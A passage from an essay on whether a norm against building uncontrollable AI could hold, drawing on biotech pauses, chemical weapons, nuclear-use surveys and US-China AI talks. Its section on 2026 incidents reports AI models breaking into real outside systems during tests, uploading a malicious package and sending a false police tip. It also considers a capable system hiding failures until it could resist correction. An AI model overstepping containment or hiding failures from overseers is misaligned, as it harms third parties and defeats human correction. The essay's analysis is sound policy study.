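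Publication does not restrain AI companies either, because they can earn money from products built with a forbidden system without telling anyone that the system exists. Governments have one partial substitute for research grants, which is control over advanced chips. Chesterman notes that American export controls have shown that Washington can limit access to them, and a company without chips is about as constrained as a biologist without a grant. But a government that withheld chips would be holding back its own industry, whereas NIH was deciding how to spend its own money.

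Chesterman also recalls a dilemma described by the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows whether control is necessary, and difficult to control later, when the risks are clearer. Mirror life is still at the early stage. A norm against uncontrollable AI faces both problems, because AI has already attracted enormous investment and people still disagree about the risks.

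### A pause that ends and a ban that lasts

Most of these pauses were meant to be temporary. Berg's group asked for a delay until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. Biologists could accept that partly because they expected to resume work soon. A company that remains determined to build superintelligence might similarly agree to stop for six months while others write safety rules. Its restraint would show that it respects a procedure, but not that it thinks building such a system is wrong.

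The condition for ending a pause also matters. The American pause of 2014 was to end when the government adopted a policy, which officials could do whether or not the research had become any safer. The Asilomar scientists had little more basis for deciding when to resume. Fredrickson writes that the experiments they considered dangerous were the ones that would have to provide the answers. AI developers could make the same objection to a ban, since nobody can be completely sure how a superintelligence behaves without building one. The biologists dealt with this problem by working first with weakened bacteria and relaxing the rules as they learned. AI researchers can study weaker systems too, but a weak system's obedience is poor evidence that a much stronger one will obey.

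Genome editing is the closest precedent for what AI campaigners want. The 2015 summit asked for safety and broad agreement in society, and the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions. Neither group named anyone who could declare the conditions met. He Jiankui could therefore decide for himself when to proceed, and an AI company could do the same. A conditional ban is more likely to last if people know who can lift it and if it continues by default. The pause on recombinant DNA was expected to end by default, because Berg's group had called for a meeting early the following year and everybody expected it to produce rules.

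### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies had several near misses of their own in the summer and autumn of 2026. One was the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests, after being told that their surroundings were simulated. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but judged that the models had discounted signs that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

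Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

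An OpenAI research model also gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

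Outsiders reacted too. In August, the journalist Matteo Wong wrote in The Atlantic that it was "past time to start worrying" (quoted in Meer). The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, and on 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies. Some lawyers think such tests fall under a research exemption. If so, the Commission may have little power over them.

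The incidents worked well as warnings, but only within a narrow range. Companies disclosed them, explained themselves and changed how they test. They treated letting a model into somebody else's computers as a violation they had to answer for, which is decent evidence of a norm about containment. It helps that violations are easy to identify, since a server is either part of the test or not.

The incidents gave much less support to a norm against building uncontrollable AI. None of these companies concluded that it should stop making more capable models. They responded with better isolation and monitoring, much as the biologists responded in 1975 with better containment. This was arguably the right response to the evidence, since the models did little damage and people regained control. Security testers had also instructed some of the models to attack computers, so the set-up was partly at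 fault, and that part would have provided little evidence about whether more capable systems can be controlled.

The companies also responded separately. Berg began by postponing his own experiment in 1971, and he and his colleagues asked everybody to stop three years later. AI companies might also move from private precautions to a shared rule, but the biologists' technique was only beginning to spread during those three years, while AI systems could improve a great deal in that time.

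Chesterman noticed a change even before these incidents. Fears about hacking had led the Trump administration to arrange government checks of some frontier models before release, although the scheme was voluntary and the testing was classified. The administration was reacting to what models could do rather than to any catastrophe, which suggests that an impressive demonstration can substitute for a disaster, at least when officials can imagine an enemy having the same ability.

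### If the first disaster leaves no time to learn

Governments could still meet after gas attacks and atomic bombs to decide what to forbid, but they might not be able to after an AI system truly escaped human control. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that there may be no "warning shots" (smaller failures that show the danger in time), and that people may not respond effectively to any that occur.

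Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments will act only after three serious losses of control, and that each has a 20% chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of recovering from all three is then about 51%. If the risk is 1% each time, the chance is about 97%. Learning from accidents is therefore a sensible plan for weak systems but a terrible one for very strong ones, and people may not know which kind they are dealing with.

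The incidents of 2026 show that smaller failures occur, so the strongest version of this fear, that the first sign of trouble will be an irreversible disaster, looks less likely. But frequent small failures can make people complacent, because each time engineers regain control, they have more reason to expect to do so again. A more capable system might also hide its failures until it could resist correction, and recorded failures would then be fewest just before the worst accident.

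An essay from the National University of Singapore concludes that the world should not wait for an AI catastrophe before building the institutions to prevent one. The biologists show that people can take similar precautions before a disaster, though they had much less at stake for themselves. Their fears also drew on disasters in other fields. Pollack had Hiroshima in mind when he worried about a monkey virus, and everybody had lived through a pandemic by the time of the warning about mirror life. AI campaigners can point to the same disasters, but they need to persuade people that an AI system is more like a virus that spreads than like a computer that somebody can switch off.

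## Does a norm hold when breaking it pays? Chemical weapons and nuclear experiments

Most of the biologists who paused their research gave up little by waiting, so their restraint is weak evidence about whether norms hold when keeping them requires a large sacrifice. An army losing a war may gain a great deal by breaking a norm. Governments have faced that temptation with chemical weapons for more than a century, and several have used them. No government has broken the nuclear taboo, so researchers have asked members of the public, officials and AI models whether they would use nuclear weapons in imaginary wars.

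### How gas became illegitimate

The prohibition on gas is older than modern gas warfare. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised one another not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread harmful gases. Hardly any army had such shells, so governments gave up little by promising. The American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan, still refused. He saw no point in ruling out a weapon that nobody had developed, and he did not think that choking soldiers was crueller than drowning sailors with a torpedo.

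In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that the declaration mattered more than the delegates expected because it set gas apart from other weapons before the war. When German troops released chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, Germany's enemies could accuse it of breaking a promise as well as of cruelty. Germany replied that it had released the gas from cylinders, not shells. Both sides went on to use gas, which killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, about 1% of the war's military dead.

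Artillery killed far more people than gas, so the death toll does not explain the revulsion at gas. Price traces part of it to an old belief that poison is a treacherous weapon. Goddard and Larkin use his work to show that people can consider a weapon taboo even if it is relatively humane. After the war, defenders of gas pointed out that it had killed fewer people than high explosives, but this did not remove the stigma.

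Price also finds that the norm owed a good deal to luck. In the early 1920s the American army's chemical branch and the chemical industry warned that gas could wipe out whole cities, hoping to protect their budgets and keep out foreign competitors. The warnings helped convince the public that gas was uniquely terrible, which was useful to the people who wanted to ban it. AI executives who warn that their own products might end civilisation could be helping their opponents in the same way.

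The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let governments make and keep them. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate with chemical weapons, and the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Italy joined without that condition, but it sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936 and justified this as a reprisal for atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but these excluded oil, and the League soon lifted them. Japan used gas in China, which, like Ethiopia, could not retaliate with gas.

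### Why the main armies did not use gas in the Second World War

Deterrence is the obvious explanation for why the main armies in Europe did not use chemical weapons against each other. Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt made a similar threat in 1943. Germany had nerve agents, which were much deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too.

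But both sides could also retaliate when their cities were bombed with explosives and firebombs, and that did not prevent the bombing. Deterrence also doesn't explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan at the end of the war, when Japan had little ability to retaliate. American planners proposed gassing the Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima, which was dug into caves and tunnels. Roosevelt reportedly refused, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island.

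Poor preparation better explains the early years, because in 1939 neither side had enough gas or protective equipment to rely on chemical weapons. Many officers also disliked gas because it drifted with the wind, slowed their own troops and required cumbersome masks and suits. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that armies neglected gas because it did not fit the way they expected to fight.

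These explanations are hard to separate from stigma. Officers who expected politicians to forbid gas had less reason to buy it or train with it, so the norm probably caused some of the unreadiness of 1939. Roosevelt had called gas inhumane and said that civilised opinion had outlawed it. Hitler is unlikely to have had the same scruple, since his regime murdered more than a million people with gas in its camps.

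Different leaders therefore held back for different reasons. A norm against uncontrollable AI might also last longer if some builders feared the AI itself, others feared their rivals, and others had never prepared to build one because they expected governments to forbid it.

### Iraq and Syria

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and later added nerve agents. It denied using chemical weapons even after UN experts confirmed their use in 1984. The Security Council condemned Iraq by name in 1986 but imposed no sanctions. The United States, which feared an Iranian victory, gave Iraq intelligence about Iranian positions.

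In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people. That summer Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used chemical weapons and claimed that Iran had used them first. Gas had helped Iraq win back territory that spring, and fear of chemical attacks on Tehran probably helped persuade Iran to accept a ceasefire.

Punishment came late and only to individuals. A Dutch court imprisoned a businessman who had sold Iraq the ingredients, and in 2010 Iraq hanged Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had ordered the attack on Halabja. UN inspectors destroyed Iraq's chemical arsenal in the 1990s, but only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. By then Iran had started its own chemical weapons programme.

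Iraq's impunity encouraged one neighbour to arm, but Halabja also helped to bring about a stricter treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It has 193 member states and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023.

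Syria had not joined the convention when its civil war began. In 2012 its government admitted having chemical weapons, and President Obama warned that using them would cross a "red line". In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people near Damascus, according to the American government. Syria blamed the rebels. Obama prepared to attack but instead accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

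Syria kept some sarin and also switched to chlorine, which anyone may own because it purifies water. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack that killed about 90 people in April 2017. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and attacked again with Britain and France in 2018, after chlorine killed 43 people in the besieged town of Douma. Douma's last rebels agreed to leave the day after the chlorine attack, so using gas probably helped the government there too.

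The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. President Assad denied using gas until rebels drove him from power in December 2024. He now lives in Russia, and French judges have sought his arrest. His government lost equipment, diplomatic standing and most of its declared arsenal because it used gas, but that was not why it lost the war.

### Poisonings, and gas in Ukraine

Some governments have used nerve agents to kill individuals. In 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. North Korea denied involvement. The women said they had thought it was a television prank, and both were free within about two years. The North Korean suspects had flown home. The United States imposed further sanctions on North Korea, which was already under many.

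In March 2018 Russian military intelligence officers poisoned a former spy, Sergei Skripal, with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after her partner found the discarded bottle of nerve agent. Russia denied responsibility and suggested that Britain had staged the attack. More than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. A British inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised the operation.

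The expulsions did not prevent another poisoning. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight, and German, French and Swedish laboratories identified a Novichok agent. Russia again denied responsibility, and the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on several officials. Yet a year earlier Russia had joined the other OPCW members in adding Novichok agents to the list of chemicals the convention controls most strictly.

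The war in Ukraine has also strained the norm, though less dramatically. The convention lets police use tear gas on crowds but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Soldiers under attack cannot tell whether a gas is tear gas or something deadlier, and armies use tear gas to drive people out of cover and shoot them. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian front contained the tear gas CS. It had no mandate to determine who had used it.

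The United States had accused Russia in May 2024 of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that such attacks had become common. Ukraine had recorded about 9,000 chemical attacks by then and directly linked at least three deaths to them. Russia denied the accusations and made similar ones against Ukraine.

Russia's punishment has been modest for a country already under heavy sanctions. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023. Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on the troops responsible and their commander, Igor Kirillov. Ukraine charged Kirillov with ordering the use of banned weapons, and its security service killed him with a bomb in Moscow the next day.

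Tear gas is a borderline case for the norm against chemical weapons, roughly as a slightly more capable model would be for a norm against building superintelligence. Few governments will risk much over the use of a gas that their own police can legally use. The United States exploited this weak point before Russia did, using large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam and arguing that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it.

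### What denial shows

A government that lies about using gas at least recognises that others consider it wrong. Soviet leaders hid their biological weapons programme for the same reason. Denial also limits what a government can do. Assad could not openly threaten a town with sarin while insisting he had none, and Russia cannot publicly train its whole army to fight with chloropicrin. By this reasoning, Tariq Aziz's admission in 1988 was worse for the norm than his earlier lies, because he was starting to argue that gas was acceptable in some circumstances.

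But denial alone is weak evidence that a norm holds. A government that denies almost every accusation may be acting out of habit, and it loses nothing by lying again. Other governments' reactions are more informative. After Salisbury, many of them accepted some inconvenience to punish an attack in another country, which they are unlikely to have done for a norm they no longer believed in.

An unpunished violation harms a norm most when everybody knows who did it and other governments conclude that they need the weapon too, as Iran did. It does less harm when they conclude that they need a stronger rule. Most governments could support a stronger rule against chemical weapons without giving up much, because modern armies have masks and precise explosives, so gas is of little use against them. The governments that still found it useful were mostly fighting rebels, civilians or badly equipped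 troops. Nobody knows whether the prohibition would have survived if gas had offered a decisive advantage in a war between great powers, as superintelligence might.

Denial would also be easier for an AI company. Assad had to claim that someone else had carried out a chemical attack, and a laboratory could test that claim. If a company sincerely believed its dangerous system was under control, there would be no known violation for a whistleblower to reveal.

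### Asking Americans to use the bomb

In a survey experiment, researchers can set exactly how much breaking a norm would help. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino told about 750 Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory. The United States could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either kind would kill the same number of civilians.

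When nuclear and conventional missiles both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to about 39% when conventional missiles had only a 70% chance, and to a slight majority when they had a 45% chance. People who weighed only military usefulness should have been indifferent in the first case and unanimous in the others. Respondents therefore had some aversion to using nuclear weapons, but many would set that aversion aside for a better chance of success. Opponents of nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies.

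Sagan and Valentino then made the choice more painful with a scenario designed to resemble President Truman's dilemma in 1945, as *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) explains. Iran has attacked an American warship, and the United States has invaded Iran and got stuck. The president can continue the ground war, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrendering. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* and The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* report what different groups of respondents chose.

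| Alternative to the ground war | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing of the city | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear strike on the city | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear strike on the city | 2 million | 48% |

Replacing ordinary bombs with a nuclear one that killed the same number of people reduced support by 11 percentage points, which roughly measures the aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. Killing twenty times as many people reduced support by only another eight points. For each nuclear strike, about 59% said they would back a president who had ordered it, including some who would not have chosen it themselves. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the public's support for protecting civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war."

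Americans are not unusual in this. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) found that Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians and the British were consistently the least willing. The French and Americans were roughly level between them. Flat prohibitions had little influence on opinion in any of the four countries. Lawfare also includes China among the countries where a majority or near-majority would support nuclear use in some circumstances, and concludes that there is no taboo.

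People also object less to nuclear use by their country's allies than by other countries. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* describes four experiments in the United States and India, in which respondents supported nuclear use by an ally or partner as much as use by their own country, but supported it less when the country was not a partner. Americans were as willing to accept an Israeli nuclear attack on Iran as an American one. A norm against uncontrollable AI could fail in the same way if Americans and Chinese each condemned only the other country's project.

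### Changing the question

Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery suspected that Sagan and Valentino had pushed people towards the bomb by offering only two options. When they repeated the Iran experiment in 2020, they let some respondents answer in their own words. According to UMass Amherst, most of those respondents rejected both the bombing and the ground war, and preferred to negotiate, withdraw or attack military targets from the air. Many could not believe that their government would consider destroying a city.

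The law also made a difference. In OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*, about 80% of respondents knew that targeting civilians is a war crime. Of those who knew, 45% preferred to strike the city, compared with 72% of those who got the question wrong. The gap doesn't prove that knowing the law changed anyone's mind, since people who dislike bombing cities may be more likely to learn that it is illegal. But Carpenter and Montgomery found that asking people to think about law and ethics before they chose made them much less likely to approve the attack.

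They also found an effect in the other direction. People who considered the Iranian scenario first were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people who answered the legal question first. The temptation to break the rule changed what they thought the rule was. This is a serious risk for any norm that relies on builders to judge their own AI systems, because builders will usually make that judgment when a profitable project is nearly ready.

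The two teams tested somewhat different things. Carpenter and Montgomery show that people look for a way to avoid a terrible choice and respond to reminders of the law, while Sagan and Valentino show what many people do when they see no way to avoid it. Real leaders have more options than a questionnaire offers, but a government that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence might feel that it had only two.

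Later work suggests that both results depend on wording and circumstances. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* describes a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that vary the same Iranian scenario. It finds no general human attitude to nuclear weapons and looks at how preferences vary with political identity, gender and the desire to punish.

Sagan and Valentino have since tested how people respond to arguments on both sides. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, their 2025 study found that counterarguments cancelled out the effect of most messages. A warning that American nuclear use would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons remained effective, while legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. This supports Paul's view that concern about precedent explains much of the restraint that Tannenwald attributes to moral belief,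 at least among the public today.

The argument that an action sets a dangerous precedent would probably be weaker against building superintelligence. It appeals to people who think others could later do the same to them, but a government that expects superintelligence to end its competition with other countries has little reason to care what example it sets. Campaigners would do better to stress the danger to the builder's own country, because that danger does not depend on what anyone does next.

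Other surveys suggest that the norm is stronger in people's beliefs than in their choices. Carpenter reports that since 2017 a steady 83% of Americans have considered nuclear use a violation of international law. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025, the share of American troops and veterans who would limit nuclear use to "extreme and limited circumstances" rose from 48% to 61%. A further 21% thought nobody should ever use nuclear weapons.

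So a real crisis made people with military training more cautious, although the imaginary crisis in the Iran experiment made civilians less cautious. However, "extreme and limited circumstances" can cover many situations. When UMass Amherst asked people who wanted limits which ones they favoured, only 62% would restrict nuclear weapons to retaliation for a nuclear attack on Americans, and 44% wanted someone besides the president to authorise their use.

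### Officials in war games

The public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so it is useful to know how officials behave. Reid Pauly studied declassified records of 26 war games that American policymakers and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players faced invented crises in which they could use nuclear weapons, but they were generally reluctant to do so. They worried about retaliation and, as Goddard and Larkin note, about being seen as warmongers.

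These players were closer to real decisions than people answering an online survey. Many knew the weapons well, and they had to defend their choices to colleagues for hours or days. But nobody would die if they chose badly, and some may have been careful because their superiors were watching. The games were also played at the height of the Cold War, so fear of Soviet retaliation is hard to separate from any dislike of the weapons themselves.

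If officials really are more restrained than the public, the nuclear taboo may depend more on the training and habits of a few thousand people than on mass opinion. That would be fairly good news for AI campaigners, who also need to persuade a small group. But a norm that depends on a small group could weaken if its members change quickly, as staff at AI companies do.

### What these tests leave out

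Goddard and Larkin think that researchers have become better at running such tests than at saying what they are testing. Many experiments combine two parts of deterrence, the severity of retaliation and its likelihood, even though one can increase while the other decreases. President Eisenhower threatened to answer an attack with massive nuclear retaliation, but critics doubted that he would do it because it would have been suicidal. An experiment that doesn't separate severity from likelihood cannot predict how people will respond in such cases.

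An AI experiment could have the same flaw. Someone may oppose building superintelligence because they think losing control is likely, or because they think it would be catastrophic. Better safety research might reassure people who think it is likely, but those who focus on how bad it would be could still reject even a small risk.

Goddard and Larkin also object that experiments treat a norm as a fixed rule that people either hold or don't. In politics, people argue about which rule applies, as they do over precise nuclear weapons. Armed drones changed the norm against assassination through this kind of argument, because governments could present "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared civilians.

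A survey respondent hears none of this unless the researcher includes it. The 2025 study of competing messages partly answers this objection, but its respondents still could not form coalitions, question a general or vote out a president. An AI builder could similarly argue that people will die during a delay whom a superintelligence could have cured, or that a dictatorship will win the race. Both are moral arguments, and campaigners who offer only a prohibition may lose to them.

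### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may soon hear such arguments from AI systems, which governments are already exploring as aids to military decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, producing about 780,000 words of reasoning. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

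In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

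The models treated the line between conventional and nuclear weapons as important but crossed it anyway. Their reasons were mostly practical, and none expressed horror. Only the much higher threshold of total annihilation restrained them. GPT-5.2 came closest to a moral objection by trying to spare civilians even when it used nuclear weapons. A clear line is therefore not enough for a norm if actors feel no obligation to stop at it.

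In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never won. When it faced defeat by a fixed date, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. Payne writes in the main text that GPT-5.2's two all-out wars followed accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, but in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose them. Gemini started its all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

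The 95% figure is probably a poor guide to what a model would advise in a real crisis. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them fond of risk, and in some scenarios told a model that its opportunity might never return. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and could start an escalation that neither side had chosen. No humans played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study in which language models behaved more aggressively than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently.

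Still, the result matters if leaders ask AI for advice, because advisers help decide which options a leader considers. Rusk and McNamara kept the first use of nuclear weapons off the list of options. An AI adviser that presented a limited nuclear strike as the fourth of six options, with an estimate of its chances of success, would put it back on the list. It might do this without aggressive intent, simply because someone asked for a complete analysis.

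The same could happen to a norm against uncontrollable AI. If an executive asked a model whether to start a risky training run, the model might carefully compare the pros and cons, but the norm depends on somebody saying that the company does not do such things. GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines is especially worrying here, since people in a race nearly always believe they have a deadline. Developers could train models to rule out some options, but they would first have to agree that they should not take those options themselves.

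### Would the public support restraint if a rival went ahead?

Pollsters usually ask people whether they support AI restraint in principle, without mentioning what could be gained by abandoning it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, most Americans opposed building superintelligence for now, and only about 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. A YouGov poll in Britain in January 2025 found that 60% favoured banning AI smarter than humans and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, commissioned the British poll.

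These majorities resemble the 80% of Americans who know that bombing civilians is a war crime. Many people who knew this still chose to bomb the city when 20,000 soldiers' lives were at stake. Support for an AI ban likewise might not survive the news that China was six months from superintelligence.

In the spring of 2025, a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on rivalry with China, found that about 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But about 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people must have given both answers. They may believe that America can be careful and still stay ahead, and the pollsters did not ask which goal they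 would give up if it could not.

Researchers could ask them in an experiment like the one about Iran. One group would read only about the danger of superintelligence, while others would also read that China had stopped, that it was continuing, or that nobody knew which. If support for a ban fell sharply only when China was continuing, the public would be playing an assurance game, and evidence of Chinese restraint would matter more than further warnings. If support fell just as much when nobody knew, an unwritten norm without inspection would be hard to sustain. The researchers should also let people answer in their own words, because many might ask for negotiations or sabotage before they agreed to race.

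Opinion in China appears more favourable to AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported by Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents were recruited online, and were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about ordinary products, and people who like those can still oppose building AI that nobody can switch off.

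## What governments and companies said and did in 2025 and 2026

If a norm against building uncontrollable AI were growing as Finnemore and Sikkink describe, campaigners would be winning over governments, including the American and Chinese ones, builders would be giving up things they wanted, and people would be criticising those who carried on. All three happened to some extent in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly concerned how people use or contain AI, and far less whether anyone should build it.

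### Campaigners win over everyone except the builders

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, signed by people who agree on little else. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Support from both parties is useful because a norm that only one party supports can disappear at the next election.

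None of the leading AI companies' chief executives signed. In 2023, however, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. That statement did not call for a ban on their work or ask them to stop any of it.

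The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December 2026.

Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, in May 2026. An encyclical can reach many of the world's roughly 1.4 billion Catholics, few of whom read open letters by computer scientists. Priests and Catholic schools can repeat its teaching for decades, so that people grow up with the norm. But papal teaching may not change what governments do. Pope Francis said at Hiroshima in 2019 that even possessing nuclear weapons was immoral, and no nuclear state has disarmed since.

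In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

This looks like the criticism of violators that a norm needs, but some of the signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and presumably do not think building superintelligence is wrong. They could share the safety researchers' dislike of hypocrisy, but a charge of hypocrisy works only against a company that has professed a standard. If campaigners press that charge too hard, other companies may decide not to make any promises.

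### A dialogue between Washington and Beijing

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI without giving a date. The United States had issued no similar statement when the Washington think tank CSIS wrote *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York. CCTV News reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

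President Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Neither government explained what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other.

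The next round was due in November. On 8 October a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to Beijing Daily. On 10 November Bessent described a meeting in Shenzhen at which the two sides would share testing methods and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

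Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of talks. The public accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session, and five days later the picture caption on a Caixin column by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described the round as scheduled for that month.

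The summit produced two vague results. Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent announced that the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 declaration by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is another norm about using AI. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work. China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's wish to keep AI under human control but described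 no agreed mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What an incident channel could do for a norm

The incident channel is the more promising part, if it ever works. In September, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an article on what it thought the November round could settle, which 华尔街见闻 republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("Yuyuan Tantian: what the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). The account wrote that each side would need to hear about model escapes and loss of control at once. Officials would have to decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly to report it, what to share, and what to do about a government that does not report.

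An unwritten norm also depends on answers to these questions. If two governments agreed on a definition of serious loss of control, they would have drawn part of the line that campaigners have struggled to draw. They would also start to build up a record of cases. If the United States told China about an AI escape and explained how it had happened, it would be treating the escape as something it had to answer for. China would also learn that the United States was worried too, which is useful to know in an assurance game.

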